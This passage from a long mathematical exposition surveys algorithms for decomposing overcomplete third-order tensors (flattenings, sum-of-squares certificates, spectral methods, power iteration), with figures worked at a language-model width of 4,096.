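For a single term $a\otimes b\otimes c$, each slice is $T_i=a_i\,bc^\top$. The slices are arranged with the same signs as the entries of the $3\times3$ matrix for the cross product with $(a_1,a_2,a_3)$, which has rank 2 because the cross product of a vector with itself is zero. Each term therefore contributes rank 2 to a matrix with $3d$ rows, which raises the limit to $3d/2$. Persu's 2018 doctoral thesis proved that this method detects the rank of generic tensors up to $3d/2$, but it did not recover the components.

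Koszul–Young flattenings extend the pattern to $2p+1$ slices for any positive integer $p$. The rows of blocks correspond to groups of $p$ slices and the columns of blocks to groups of $p+1$. If adding slice $i$ to the row's group gives the column's group, the block is $T_i$ or $-T_i$. Otherwise it is zero. The matrix has $\binom{2p+1}{p}d$ rows and as many columns, while a single generic term has rank $\binom{2p}{p}$. The ratio is

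$$\frac{\binom{2p+1}{p}}{\binom{2p}{p}}\,d=\frac{2p+1}{p+1}\,d=\Big(2-\frac1{p+1}\Big)d .$$

| $p$ | Rows of the matrix at $d=4096$ | Rank of one term | Upper limit on $r$ | Limit at $d=4096$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12,288 | 2 | $1.5\,d$ | 6,144 |
| 2 | 40,960 | 6 | $1.67\,d$ | 6,826 |
| 3 | 143,360 | 20 | $1.75\,d$ | 7,168 |
| 9 | 378,380,288 | 48,620 | $1.9\,d$ | 7,782 |

Kothari and colleagues proved that for generic components in high enough dimension, the contributions add up almost to this limit. They also gave an algorithm that, for any fixed $\varepsilon>0$, decomposes generic tensors of rank up to $(2-\varepsilon)d$ in polynomial time once $d$ is large enough.

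At the width of a language model, "large enough" is a real restriction. With $q$ slices, where $q$ must be at least 18, the proven bound for decomposition is

$$r\le 2d\Big(1-\frac4q\Big)-\frac{q^3}{4}.$$

For $d=4096$, the best choice is $q=18$ slices, which guarantees only 4,913 components. This is well below the roughly 8,000 suggested by the limit $2d$, and below Koiran's 5,461. The bound exceeds Koiran's only when $d$ is at least about 6,600. The algorithm may well succeed at higher ranks than the proof covers, but with 18 slices the matrix already has about 199 million rows.

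The two results also do not automatically apply to moments, which are symmetric tensors. Koiran's guarantee and that of Kothari and colleagues both hold for generic $a_i$, $b_i$ and $c_i$ chosen separately, whereas a symmetric decomposition uses the same vector in all three positions. The uniqueness theorems have the same limitation, and Kothari and colleagues list the symmetric case as an open problem.

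### Finding rank-one matrices in a subspace

The rank of $M(T)$ gives the number of components but not the components themselves. To find them, Kothari and colleagues start from the column space of $M(T)$, which contains the columns contributed by every term. They intersect it with the space of vectors that are zero outside a chosen set of rows. After a change of coordinates, the result is a space of $(p+1)\times d$ matrices spanned by the $r$ matrices $a_i'b_i^\top$, where $a_i'$ consists of the first $p+1$ entries of $a_i$. Linear algebra gives some basis of this space, but usually not the rank-one matrices themselves.

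Johnston, Lovitz and Vijayaraghavan published a method for this problem in 2023. A small example is the space of diagonal matrices with diagonal entries $c_1$ and $c_1+c_2$, where $c_1$ and $c_2$ can be any numbers. A nonzero matrix in this space has rank one only if its determinant $c_1^2+c_1c_2$ is zero. The method treats $c_1^2$, $c_1c_2$ and $c_2^2$ as three separate unknowns, so this condition becomes a single linear equation with a two-dimensional solution space. The solutions $(0,0,1)$ and $(1,-1,1)$ span that space. They come from $(c_1,c_2)=(0,1)$ and $(1,-1)$, which give the only two rank-one matrices up to scaling, each with a single nonzero entry.

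For larger matrices, every $2\times2$ block of entries gives one such equation. If there are enough independent equations, the solution space is spanned by $r$ matrices of the form $cc^\top$, one for each hidden rank-one matrix. The $r$ vectors $c$ have $r$ entries each and are linearly independent, so simultaneous diagonalization can separate them, even though the original problem had too many components for its dimension.

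Johnston, Lovitz and Vijayaraghavan proved that the method works for generic subspaces of $m\times n$ matrices with dimension up to about $mn/4$. Dastidar, Weicht and Wein raised the bound to about $mn/2$ in *Improving the Threshold for Finding Rank-1 Matrices in a Subspace* (2025). They also showed that above about $mn/\sqrt2$ there are too few equations for the number of unknown products, and their experiments suggest that the method works up to that point. The improvement does not raise the rank limit for $d\times d\times d$ tensors. With $p=9$ and $d=4096$, the older bound already allows 9,213 components, so the flattening sets the limit.

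To finish, Kothari and colleagues repeat the procedure with $b$ and $c$ exchanged, match each $b_i$ to its $c_i$ by comparing the entries of $a_i$ recovered in both runs, and solve a linear system for the remaining entries of $a_i$.

### How far flattenings can go

Kothari and colleagues also asked whether a better flattening could get closer to $d^{3/2}$. They studied flattenings with additive rank, meaning that for generic components the rank of $M(T)$ equals the sum of the ranks contributed by each term.

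If a flattening transforms only the vector $a$ and leaves $bc^\top$ unchanged, as Koszul–Young flattenings do, additivity requires $r\le n_2+n_3$ for an $n_1\times n_2\times n_3$ tensor. This bound is $2d$ when all three dimensions equal $d$, so Koszul–Young flattenings are essentially the best of this type. If we allow any linear map from tensors to matrices, the bound becomes $6d+2$, or 24,578 at $d=4096$. The true limit for linear maps lies between $2d$ and $6d$, but no one knows where.

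Flattenings with entries of higher degree seemed more promising. If the entries of $M(T)$ are quadratic in the entries of $T$, then $M(T)$ contains a term for each pair of components, about $r^2/2$ in all. If the matrix had on the order of $d^3$ rows and each pair contributed only a constant rank, the ranks could add up until $r^2$ reached about $d^3$, that is, until $r$ reached about $d^{3/2}$. Kothari and colleagues proved that this cannot happen. For flattenings of degree $k$, additivity over groups of $k$ distinct components requires

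$$r\le 64k^2d .$$

For a fixed degree, this bound grows only in proportion to $d$, so it eventually falls far below $d^{3/2}$, but the constant is large. At $d=4096$, the bound is 262,144 for $k=1$, which equals $d^{3/2}$, and four times as high for $k=2$. For quadratic flattenings ($k=2$), it falls below $d^{3/2}$ only when $d$ exceeds 65,536. The result therefore does not exclude a quadratic flattening that reaches $d^{3/2}$ at the width of our running example.

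The theorems also leave several approaches open at every width. An algorithm might recover $r$ from the rank of $M(T)$ through a more complicated relationship than additivity. The bound rises with the degree, and Kothari and colleagues do not know whether higher degrees help. The theorems apply only to algorithms that use flattenings, so they do not cover Koiran's approach, which uses commuting extensions. Kothari and colleagues note, however, that commuting extensions also seem to have a natural breaking point at $2d$.

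### An algorithm under Kruskal's condition

Kruskal's theorem does not provide a fast algorithm. In 2014 Bhaskara, Charikar, Moitra and Vijayaraghavan offered \$100 for settling whether a polynomial-time algorithm exists under its condition. Domanov and De Lathauwer had an algorithm that year, but it takes exponential time when the three lists of vectors have similar Kruskal ranks, as they do in a moment tensor. *Border rank=rank for Kruskal tensors and a Kruskal's theorem for skew decompositions* (August 2026) still mentions the question of whether a polynomial-time version exists. In a 2026 preprint, Sivan claims that a polynomial-time algorithm exists under the more general Lovitz–Petrov condition.

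For a third-order tensor, Sivan's method starts with a random vector $g=(x,y,z)$ of length $3d$, made of three blocks of length $d$. Each block contracts the tensor in a different position:

$$T_x=\sum_i\langle a_i,x\rangle\, b_ic_i^\top,\qquad T_y=\sum_i\langle b_i,y\rangle\, a_ic_i^\top,\qquad T_z=\sum_i\langle c_i,z\rangle\, a_ib_i^\top .$$

The alternating contraction combines them into one $3d\times3d$ matrix:

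$$\Omega_g=\begin{pmatrix}0&T_z&-T_y\\-T_z^\top&0&T_x\\T_y^\top&-T_x^\top&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The signs follow the same cross-product pattern as in Strassen's flattening, and each term of the tensor again contributes a matrix of rank 2. The column space of this matrix is the plane of vectors $(\alpha a_i,\beta b_i,\gamma c_i)$ that are perpendicular to $g$. Under the Lovitz–Petrov condition, the $r$ planes are linearly independent, so $\Omega_g$ has rank $2r$.

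As in simultaneous diagonalization, the algorithm needs a second matrix with the same structure. An independent random vector would give different planes, so Sivan draws $h$ at random from the vectors with $\Omega_gh=0$, which are exactly those perpendicular to all $r$ planes. Each term's contribution to $\Omega_h$ is therefore a multiple $\rho_i$ of its contribution to $\Omega_g$. On the $2r$-dimensional column space, the quotient $\Omega_h\Omega_g^{-1}$ multiplies every vector in the $i$-th plane by $\rho_i$, so each eigenvalue occurs twice and its eigenspace is the plane of one component. Projecting onto that plane isolates a single term, whose blocks are multiples of $a_ib_i^\top$ and $a_ic_i^\top$. The algorithm recovers the vectors from these blocks.

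This construction also explains the inequality in Kruskal's theorem. The vector $g$ satisfies $\Omega_gg=0$, but choosing $h=g$ makes every $\rho_i$ equal to 1 and separates nothing. The choice of $h$ therefore requires at least one more direction, so the $3d$-dimensional space must have at least two dimensions left after the $r$ planes take up $2r$. This gives $3d\ge2r+2$.

We can check the method on the five components in four dimensions that defeated simultaneous diagonalization. Take

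$$g=(1,1,2,9;\ 1,2,1,8;\ 2,1,1,7).$$

Then $\Omega_g$ is a $12\times12$ matrix of rank 10, and one of the vectors it sends to zero is

$$h=(3,4,10,9;\ 3,8,5,8;\ 6,4,5,7).$$

The first coordinate vector has inner products $1,1,2$ with the three blocks of $g$ and $3,3,6$ with those of $h$, so its eigenvalue is 3. The other coordinate vectors have eigenvalues 4, 5 and 1. The vector $(1,1,1,1)$ has inner products $13,12,11$ and $26,24,22$, so its eigenvalue is 2. The five eigenvalues are different, so the method separates all five components.

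For components in general position, the Lovitz–Petrov condition allows $r$ up to $(3d-2)/2$, which is 6,143 at $d=4096$. If Sivan's proof is correct, this guarantee is higher at that width than the explicit bounds of Koiran and of Kothari and colleagues. The Kothari bound overtakes it only above roughly $d=19{,}500$. Sivan's guarantee also covers symmetric tensors, because it requires only that the condition hold for the particular components. But $d^{3/2}$ is about 43 times larger, and this result does not settle whether any algorithm can reach that rank without random components.

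The proof assumes exact arithmetic on real numbers and exact solutions of polynomial equations. Sivan does not analyse the effect of errors in the tensor. The method could be sensitive to them, since it has to distinguish thousands of eigenvalues and divide by the differences between them to compute its projections. A tensor estimated from samples would also generally not give a matrix of rank exactly $2r$.

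No one appears to have independently checked the proof yet. Sivan has released a reference implementation, and reports using ChatGPT to brainstorm, check and refine arguments while taking responsibility for checking every proof. The example above confirms the mechanism in one small case, but the general argument still needs review.

### The gap between generic and random components

Known algorithms can recover up to about $d^{3/2}$ random components. Kothari and colleagues explain why these algorithms do not extend to smoothed components. Many of them look for unit vectors $u$ that maximize $\sum_i\langle a_i,u\rangle^3$. When the components are random and have equal length, this sum has a separate peak near each one. Suppose instead that an adversary starts with $r$ copies of the same unit vector and perturbs each randomly by a vector of length 0.01. The components are all different, but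 the sum is largest near the shared direction, and that maximum does not identify any individual component.

Smoothed components may still have enough structure for another method to work, but so far, polynomial-time algorithms with proven tolerance to noise handle at most a few more than $d$ of them in third-order tensors. Chen and Rademacher's algorithm tolerates errors, but its running time grows exponentially with the number of components beyond $d$. Koiran leaves the analysis of noise to future work, as do Kothari and colleagues. For exact tensors with generic components, the limit is just under $2d$.

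Nobody has proved that this gap has to exist. Wein's lower bound near $d^{3/2}$ assumes that the components come from a known random distribution, so its technique does not directly apply to generic components. Kothari and colleagues suggest, based on the limits on flattenings, that the generic case may be fundamentally harder. They find no such gap for fourth-order tensors, where algorithms for generic components already reach ranks proportional to $d^2$, the limit suggested by the lower bounds for random components.

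## How do algorithms decompose random tensors of rank up to d^{3/2}?

Random components on the unit sphere have small inner products, about $1/\sqrt d$ in size, and each inner product is equally likely to be positive or negative. The algorithms that reach ranks near $d^{3/2}$ depend on both properties, because small inner products limit how much the components interfere with each other and random signs make much of the remaining interference cancel.

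### Peaks of a cubic polynomial

A symmetric third-order tensor defines a cubic polynomial, which we met earlier in the planar examples:

$$T(x,x,x)=\sum_{i=1}^r\langle a_i,x\rangle^3 .$$

At the component $a_1$, the polynomial $\sum_i\langle a_i,x\rangle^3$ equals $1+\sum_{i\ge2}\langle a_i,a_1\rangle^3$. Each term in the second sum is about $d^{-3/2}$ in size and has a random sign. With 131,072 components in 4,096 dimensions, these terms add up to about 0.005. At a unit vector unrelated to the components, the polynomial has only small terms like these, so its value is close to zero.

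Ge and Ma (2015), in *Decomposing Overcomplete 3rd Order Tensors using Sum-of-Squares Algorithms*, proved that when $r\ll d^{3/2}$, the largest value of $T(x,x,x)$ over the whole unit sphere is close to 1, and only vectors near a component attain values close to 1. An algorithm can therefore find a component by finding a unit vector where this polynomial is nearly 1. But maximizing a cubic polynomial over a sphere is hard in general, so the algorithm has to use the special form of this one.

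### Certificates made of squares

A sum-of-squares certificate proves an inequality by writing the difference of its two sides as a sum of squares. Suppose there are two components in the plane, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, so that $T(x,x,x)=x_1^3+x_2^3$. For every $x$ on the unit circle,

$$1-x_1^3-x_2^3=\tfrac12(x_1-x_1^2)^2+\tfrac12(x_2-x_2^2)^2+(x_1x_2)^2 .$$

The right side cannot be negative, so the polynomial never exceeds 1. On the circle, the right side is zero only at $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, so the maximum occurs only at the components.

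A semidefinite program, a type of convex optimization over matrices, can search for such certificates. For polynomials of degree up to $k$, the search takes time $d^{O(k)}$, which is polynomial in $d$ if $k$ is fixed. The same program can also take constraints on $x$ and either prove them contradictory or return a pseudo-expectation, written $\tilde{\mathbb E}$. A pseudo-expectation assigns a number to every polynomial of degree up to $k$, much as averaging over a random $x$ would. It is linear, assigns 1 to the constant 1, and never assigns a negative number to a square.

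A pseudo-expectation obeys every inequality that has a certificate of degree $k$ or less, even if no actual random $x$ has the averages it assigns. If such a certificate shows that $T(x,x,x)$ is large only near the components, a pseudo-expectation with a large value of $\tilde{\mathbb E}[T(x,x,x)]$ must contain information about where the components are.

### The bound that sets the rank

For random tensors, Ge and Ma's certificate starts with the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which has a sum-of-squares proof. Write $c_{ij}$ for the inner product $\langle a_i,a_j\rangle$ and $y_i$ for $\langle a_i,x\rangle$. For a unit vector $x$, the inequality gives

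$$T(x,x,x)^2\le\Big\|\sum_iy_i^2\,a_i\Big\|^2=\sum_iy_i^4+\sum_{i\ne j}c_{ij}\,y_i^2\,y_j^2 .$$

They proved that the sum of fourth powers is at most $1$ plus about $r/d^{3/2}$. The remaining task is to show that the double sum is small for every $x$ at once.

This double sum is quadratic in the $d^2$ entries of $x\otimes x$, so a $d^2\times d^2$ matrix can represent it, and the largest eigenvalue of the matrix then limits its value. But more than one matrix represents the same polynomial. The obvious choice is

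$$N=\sum_{i\ne j}c_{ij}\,(a_i\otimes a_i)(a_j\otimes a_j)^\top .$$

Its norm, the largest factor by which it stretches a vector, is about $r/d$. This is because adding back the terms with $i=j$ gives the product of a $d^2\times d$ flattening of $T$ with its transpose. That product has at most $d$ nonzero eigenvalues, and they sum to about $r$. The bound is therefore useless once the tensor is overcomplete.

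Ge and Ma rearranged the same numbers into a different matrix:

$$M=\sum_{i\ne j}c_{ij}\,(a_i\otimes a_j)(a_i\otimes a_j)^\top .$$

Both matrices give the same value on vectors of the form $x\otimes x$, but $M$ has a much smaller norm.

A crude estimate improves on $r/d$ for small $r$. Let $A$ be the matrix whose columns are the components. Then $AA^\top=\sum_i a_ia_i^\top$ has trace $r$, spread almost evenly over $d$ directions, so its norm is about $r/d$. The matrix $M$ equals $(A\otimes A)\,D\,(A\otimes A)^\top$, where $D$ is diagonal with the inner products as entries. Multiplying the norms bounds the norm of $M$ by at most $(r/d)^2\cdot d^{-1/2}=r^2/d^{5/2}$, which stays below 1 only up to $r=d^{5/4}$, or 32,768 at $d=4096$.

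This estimate treats all the inner products as if they had the same sign. To use the cancellation, we multiply each component $a_i$ by an independent random sign $\sigma_i$. This does not change the distribution of the components, because $a_i$ and $-a_i$ are equally likely. Each matrix $(a_i\otimes a_j)(a_i\otimes a_j)^\top$ also stays the same, because it contains each vector twice, but its weight $\langle a_i,a_j\rangle$ is multiplied by $\sigma_i\sigma_j$. These products are not independent, but by a decoupling theorem we can replace $\sigma_j$ with a new independent random sign $\tau_j$, which changes the bound by at most a constant factor.

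A sum of fixed symmetric matrices $Q_j$ with independent random signs typically has norm of about $\|\sum_jQ_j^2\|^{1/2}$, up to logarithmic factors. We can apply this rule twice. For a fixed $i$, let

$$S_i=\sum_{j\ne i}\tau_j\langle a_i,a_j\rangle\,a_ja_j^\top .$$

The squares of its terms are $\langle a_i,a_j\rangle^2a_ja_j^\top$. Since $\langle a_i,a_j\rangle^2$ is about $1/d$ and $\sum_ja_ja_j^\top$ has norm $r/d$, the squares add up to about $r/d^2$, and $S_i$ has norm about $\sqrt r/d$. The full matrix is $\sum_i\sigma_i\,(a_ia_i^\top)\otimes S_i$. The squares of its terms add up to at most about

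$$\frac{r}{d^2}\cdot\Big\|\sum_ia_ia_i^\top\Big\|\approx\frac{r}{d^2}\cdot\frac rd=\frac{r^2}{d^3},$$

and taking the square root gives

$$\|M\|\lesssim\frac{r}{d^{3/2}} .$$

The terms with $i=j$ are the signal. Each one is $(a_i\otimes a_i)(a_i\otimes a_i)^\top$, which has norm 1. The cross terms therefore stay below the signal until $r$ approaches $d^{3/2}$. All the vectors $a_i\otimes a_i$ also have a small component along the flattened identity matrix, but rescaling that single direction removes the effect.

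| $r$ at $d=4096$ | Norm of $N$, about $r/d$ | Estimate for $M$ without cancellation | Estimate for $M$ with cancellation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| 131,072 | 32 | 16 | 0.5 |
| 262,144 | 64 | 64 | 1 |
| 1,048,576 | 256 | 1,024 | 4 |

These figures omit constants and logarithmic factors, which are not small at this width. Since $\ln 4096$ is about 8.3, one logarithmic factor would raise 0.06 to 0.5.

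### Extracting the components

The certificate bounds the polynomial but does not give the components. Ge and Ma find each component by solving a semidefinite program for a pseudo-expectation in which $x$ has length 1, $T(x,x,x)$ is at least $1-1/\log d$, and $\langle s,x\rangle^2\le1/8$ for every component $s$ already found. Any component not yet found satisfies these constraints, so the program has a solution.

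From their inequalities they deduce that $\sum_i\tilde{\mathbb E}[\langle a_i,x\rangle^{2k}]$ is at least $e^{-\varepsilon k}$ for a small constant $\varepsilon$. At least one component must contribute at least $1/r$ of this sum. If $k$ were small, the factor $1/r$ would make the resulting bound too weak, but once $k$ exceeds $(\log r)/\varepsilon$, it lowers the bound by at most another factor of $e^{-\varepsilon k}$. For $r=131{,}072$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, this threshold is about 118. A procedure that Boaz Barak, Jonathan Kelner and David Steurer developed for dictionary learning then reweights the pseudo-expectation until it concentrates near one component, and outputs the mean.

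Because the degree grows with $\log d$, the running time is $d^{O(\log d)}$. This is quasi-polynomial, which means it grows faster than any fixed power of $d$ but far more slowly than an exponential. The algorithm was the first to decompose third-order tensors whose rank grows faster than $d$ in quasi-polynomial time or better. It finds each component to within a distance of 0.1, and a local iterative method can then refine the answer.

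Ma, Shi and Steurer (2016), in *Polynomial-time tensor decompositions with sum-of-squares*, removed the dependence on $\log d$ in the exponent. Instead of concentrating the pseudo-expectation on one component, they give it a slight random bias and compute eigenvectors, as in simultaneous diagonalization. In the simplest case, with $r$ perpendicular components, they draw a random Gaussian vector $g$ and form

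$$M_g=\tilde{\mathbb E}\big[\langle g,x\rangle\,xx^\top\big].$$

If $x$ were equally likely to be any of the components, this matrix would be $\frac1r\sum_i\langle g,a_i\rangle a_ia_i^\top$, and its eigenvectors would be the components. But the constraints allow small errors, which can all point in the same direction. For example, if $x$ takes the values $a_i+\varepsilon w$ for one fixed vector $w$, every value is close to a component, but the shared $w$ can dominate the top eigenvector.

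Ma and colleagues prevent this by requiring $\tilde{\mathbb E}[xx^\top]$ to have norm at most $1/r$. This constraint acts like entropy maximization, forcing the solution to spread over all the components and ruling out a strong shared direction. With probability at least $1/\mathrm{poly}(d)$, the random vector $g$ then gives one component enough extra weight for the top eigenvector to reveal it, so polynomially many attempts are enough.

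More than $d$ components cannot all be orthogonal, but their tensor powers can be nearly orthogonal. For example, $\langle a_i^{\otimes3}, a_j^{\otimes3}\rangle = \langle a_i,a_j\rangle^3$, which has magnitude about $d^{-3/2}$ for random unit vectors. The pseudo-expectation estimates the higher moments in which these powers appear, and the eigenvector step uses those estimates.

The method also tolerates errors in the tensor if their $d\times d^2$ flattening has a norm well below 1. Independent Gaussian errors with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each entry give a norm of about $\sigma d$, so $\sigma$ must be well below $1/4096\approx0.00024$. For comparison, a typical entry of the tensor is about 0.0014 with 131,072 components. Ma and colleagues note that a sum-of-squares version of the norm relaxes the requirement on $\sigma$ to about $d^{-3/4}$, or 0.002, again ignoring logarithmic factors.

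None of these methods is practical at the width of a language model. Ge and Ma bound the polynomial with a degree-12 certificate, which involves a matrix with one row for each product of six coordinates, or about $6.6\times10^{18}$ rows at $d=4096$.

### Replacing the semidefinite program with an explicit matrix

The proof suggests a shortcut. The matrix that contains both the signal and the cross terms can be computed directly from $T$, without knowing the components:

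$$F_{(p,q),(s,t)}=\sum_{k=1}^dT_{psk}\,T_{qtk}
\quad\Longrightarrow\quad
F=\sum_{i,j}c_{ij}\,(a_i\otimes a_j)(a_i\otimes a_j)^\top .$$

A spectral algorithm gets its answer from the eigenvectors of such a matrix. Samuel Hopkins, Tselil Schramm, Jonathan Shi and David Steurer developed the first one for random third-order tensors of rank well beyond $d$ in *Fast spectral algorithms from sum-of-squares proofs* (2015). Their algorithm ran in polynomial time, which Ma and colleagues later achieved with semidefinite programs, but it only reached rank $d^{4/3}$, up to logarithmic factors.

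Their matrix has the same form as $F$, except that a different number replaces the inner product $c_{ij}$. They need a random vector $g$ to give the components unequal weights, and they introduce it through a third copy of the tensor. The weight of a cross term then becomes

$$\sum_k\langle g,a_k\rangle\langle a_k,a_i\rangle\langle a_k,a_j\rangle ,$$

a sum of about $r$ terms of size $1/d$ with random signs, or about $\sqrt r/d$ in total. For $r=131{,}072$ this is 0.09, compared with 0.016 for the inner product. The weights are larger by a factor of $\sqrt{r/d}$, and so is the norm of the cross terms:

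$$\frac{r}{d^{3/2}}\cdot\sqrt{\frac rd}=\frac{r^{3/2}}{d^2}.$$

This reaches 1 at $r=d^{4/3}$, which is 65,536 components when $d=4096$. At 131,072 components it is about 2.8, while the norm with inner-product weights is only 0.5.

*Fast algorithm for overcomplete order-3 tensor decomposition* (Ding, d'Orsi and colleagues, 2022) closed the gap with a spectral algorithm that reaches rank $d^{3/2}$, again up to logarithmic factors.

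| Algorithm | Rank, without logarithmic factors | At $d=4096$ | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ge and Ma | $d^{3/2}$ | 262,144 | $d^{O(\log d)}$ |
| *Fast spectral algorithms from sum-of-squares proofs* | $d^{4/3}$ | 65,536 | less than $d^6$ |
| Ma and colleagues | $d^{3/2}$ | 262,144 | polynomial, at least $(rd)^{12}$ |
| Ding and colleagues | $d^{3/2}$ | 262,144 | about $d^{6.05}$ |

Ding and colleagues give the estimate of $(rd)^{12}$. At $d=4096$ and $r=131{,}072$, that is about $10^{105}$ operations, compared with about $10^{22}$ for their own method.

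### The 2022 algorithm step by step

The matrix $F$ has the right signal and small cross terms, but it weights all the components equally, so its eigenvectors can be arbitrary mixtures of the vectors $a_i\otimes a_i$. The usual remedy, contracting two of its four indices with a random vector, leaves a $d\times d$ matrix, which has at most $d$ independent eigenvectors and so cannot separate more than $d$ components.

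Ding and colleagues therefore lift the tensor to order six before contracting it. They connect four copies of $T$ in a tensor network, a diagram in which each node is a tensor and each edge means that two tensors share an index and we sum over it. One copy sits in the centre, and each of its three indices connects to another copy. The outer copies have two free indices each, so the result has six:

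$$\sum_{i,j,k,l}c_{ij}\,c_{ik}\,c_{il}\;(a_ja_j^\top)\otimes(a_ka_k^\top)\otimes(a_la_l^\top).$$

When all four indices are equal, the inner products $c_{ij}$, $c_{ik}$ and $c_{il}$ are 1 and the terms add up to $\sum_ia_i^{\otimes6}$. All other terms are errors, which fall into six patterns according to which of the four copies use the same component. The random-sign argument bounds each pattern separately. For example, if the outer copies all use one component and the centre uses another, the weight is $\langle a_i,a_j\rangle^3$ and the total norm is about $\sqrt r/d^{3/2}$. The worst patterns have norm $r/d^{3/2}$, the same as the cross terms in $F$, so lifting allows more components without lowering the rank limit.

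The algorithm next truncates the matrix. As a $d^3\times d^3$ matrix, the signal has rank $r$, so the algorithm keeps only the top $r$ eigenvectors and discards the rest of the error. But the random contraction will act on the same numbers rearranged as a $d^4\times d^2$ matrix, where the untreated error has norm at least about $\sqrt{r/d}$, or 5.7 for 131,072 components. The algorithm therefore reduces any singular value above 1 to 1 in two such arrangements. This limits the error and barely affects the signal, whose norm in these arrangements is close to 1.

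A random contraction can now separate the components. The algorithm treats the result as a $d^2\times d^2\times d^2$ tensor and contracts it with a Gaussian vector $g$ of length $d^2$:

$$\sum_i\langle g,a_i\otimes a_i\rangle\,(a_i\otimes a_i)(a_i\otimes a_i)^\top+\text{error}.$$

Sometimes one weight $\langle g,a_i\otimes a_i\rangle$ is large enough relative to all the other terms that the top singular vector is close to $a_i\otimes a_i$. Rearranged as a $d\times d$ matrix, that vector is nearly $a_ia_i^\top$, whose top singular vector is $a_i$ or $-a_i$. The algorithm can determine the sign from the cubic polynomial $T(b,b,b)$, which is close to 1 for $b=a_i$ and $-1$ for $b=-a_i$. It also uses this polynomial to reject failed attempts.

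Each attempt recovers a typical component with probability about $1/d^2$, so the algorithm makes about $d^2$ attempts, times a logarithmic factor. At $d=4096$, $d^2$ is roughly 17 million. Together, the attempts recover at least 99% of the components, and each estimate has an inner product of at least 0.99 with the true component.

The algorithm finds the remaining components by subtracting $\sum_ib_i^{\otimes6}$ for the components $b_i$ it has already found and repeating the procedure. The initial estimates are too rough to subtract. For 131,072 components, Ding and colleagues' formula puts the error left by the subtraction at about 45, which would make the remaining signal undetectable. The algorithm therefore first improves each estimate by power iteration, which repeatedly replaces $b$ with the normalized vector $T(b,b,\cdot)$. This reduces the error given by the formula to about $r^2/d^3$,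 or 0.25. Each round leaves at most 1% of the components for the next, so a logarithmic number of rounds is enough.

A direct implementation would have to handle a $d^3\times d^3$ matrix with about $5\times10^{21}$ entries. Ding and colleagues never write out this matrix. They multiply it by a vector using a few smaller matrix products, working through the network one copy of $T$ at a time. This reduces the total time to about $d^{6.05}$, roughly the square of the number of entries in $T$.

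Memory is a harder limit. The algorithm stores $r$ eigenvectors of length $d^3$. For 131,072 components, that is about $9\times10^{15}$ numbers, or 72 petabytes in double precision. The exponent of 6.05 also relies on fast matrix multiplication methods that are mainly of theoretical interest.

The logarithmic factors affect the theorem's guarantee even more. To keep the proof simple, Ding and colleagues assume that $r\le d^{3/2}/(\log r)^{10000}$, which allows an overcomplete tensor only if $d$ has more than 100,000 digits. The true requirement is presumably much milder, but the proof guarantees nothing at $d=4096$, and the paper reports no experiments that could show whether the algorithm works at that size.

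### Recovery error

The algorithm returns each component to within a distance of about $\sqrt r/d$. This error comes from the power iteration. Even if we start exactly at $a_1$, one step gives

$$T(a_1,a_1,\cdot)=a_1+\sum_{i\ge2}\langle a_i,a_1\rangle^2a_i .$$

The extra terms have length about $1/d$ and point in unrelated directions, so their sum has length about $\sqrt r/d$. The iteration therefore converges to a point near $a_1$ rather than to $a_1$ itself.

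At $d=4096$ the error is about 0.03 for 16,384 components and 0.09, an angle of roughly five degrees, for 131,072. Two different components are almost 90 degrees apart, so it is clear which one the algorithm has found. If the tensor is exact, a method by Animashree Anandkumar, Rong Ge and Majid Janzamin, which Ding and colleagues cite, can reach any desired accuracy in polynomial time by subtracting the estimated interference of the other components.

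### Why smoothed components break the method

The argument for $r/d^{3/2}$ uses the randomness of the components to ensure that their inner products with one another are small, that $\sum_ia_ia_i^\top$ is spread evenly over all directions, and that flipping the sign of a component leaves its distribution unchanged. Randomly perturbing components chosen by an adversary, as in smoothed analysis, guarantees none of these properties.

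Even a slight common tendency can be enough to break the bound. Suppose that each component has an inner product of about 0.1 with one fixed unit vector $u$ and is otherwise random. This adds only $0.1^2=0.01$ to the inner product of two components, less than the random part of about 0.016. But the addition is always positive, so it does not cancel. We can measure its effect by evaluating the cross terms of $F$ at $u\otimes u$, which gives

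$$\sum_{i\ne j}\langle a_i,a_j\rangle\langle a_i,u\rangle^2\langle a_j,u\rangle^2 .$$

With 16,384 components in 4,096 dimensions, this is about 300, while the bound for fully random components is 0.06. The cubic polynomial reaches about 18 at $u$, so its highest peak is near the shared direction, as in the earlier example of perturbed copies of one vector.

One could detect and remove a single shared direction like this. But an adversary can divide the components into many groups, each with a different shared direction, and small perturbations will not break up the groups. Ma and colleagues proved that their approach works for fourth-order tensors with smoothed components up to rank $d^2/10$, but they left the third-order case open even for rank $d^{1.01}$.

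Ding and colleagues show that the steps after the lifting work for any set of components, random or not, that meets a list of conditions, including lengths close to 1, squared inner products of at most about $1/d$, and an even spread over directions. A particular set of non-random feature directions could meet these conditions, but the cross terms in the lifting step would still have to cancel for some reason other than randomness.

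Features that differ in frequency also violate the assumption of equal length, and lifting magnifies the differences. If component $i$ has weight $\kappa_i$ in the third cumulant, its signal in the order-six tensor is proportional to $\kappa_i^4$, because the tensor network contains four copies of $T$. Features active on 1% and 0.01% of inputs have weights that differ by a factor of about 100, which becomes about $10^8$ in the lifted tensor. With an exact tensor, one could try to recover the frequent features first, subtract them very accurately and repeat on the rest, but the theorems for equal-length components do not cover that procedure.

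## Does simple iterative optimization reach the same rank?

Ding and colleagues use power iteration only to refine estimates from their spectral method. Power iteration alone would take far less computation, but it needs a good starting point for every component, and those are hard to find. One step takes about $d^3$ operations, or 69 billion at $d=4096$. Given those starting points, it could recover 131,072 components in roughly $10^{16}$ operations, up to logarithmic factors, compared with about $10^{22}$ for the full spectral method.

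### How one step changes the correlation

Tensor power iteration takes a unit vector $x$ and repeats the update

$$x\ \leftarrow\ \frac{T(x,x,\cdot)}{\|T(x,x,\cdot)\|},\qquad T(x,x,\cdot)=\sum_{i=1}^r\langle a_i,x\rangle^2\,a_i .$$

The vector $T(x,x,\cdot)$ points along the gradient of the cubic polynomial $T(x,x,x)$, so the update is gradient ascent on the sphere with an infinite step size. Anandkumar, Ge and Janzamin (2014) note in *Guaranteed Non-Orthogonal Tensor Decomposition via Alternating Rank-1 Updates* that such updates can run directly on samples, so there is no need to store the tensor. For a third cumulant, $T(x,x,\cdot)$ is the average of $\langle y,x\rangle^2y$ over the centred activations $y$.

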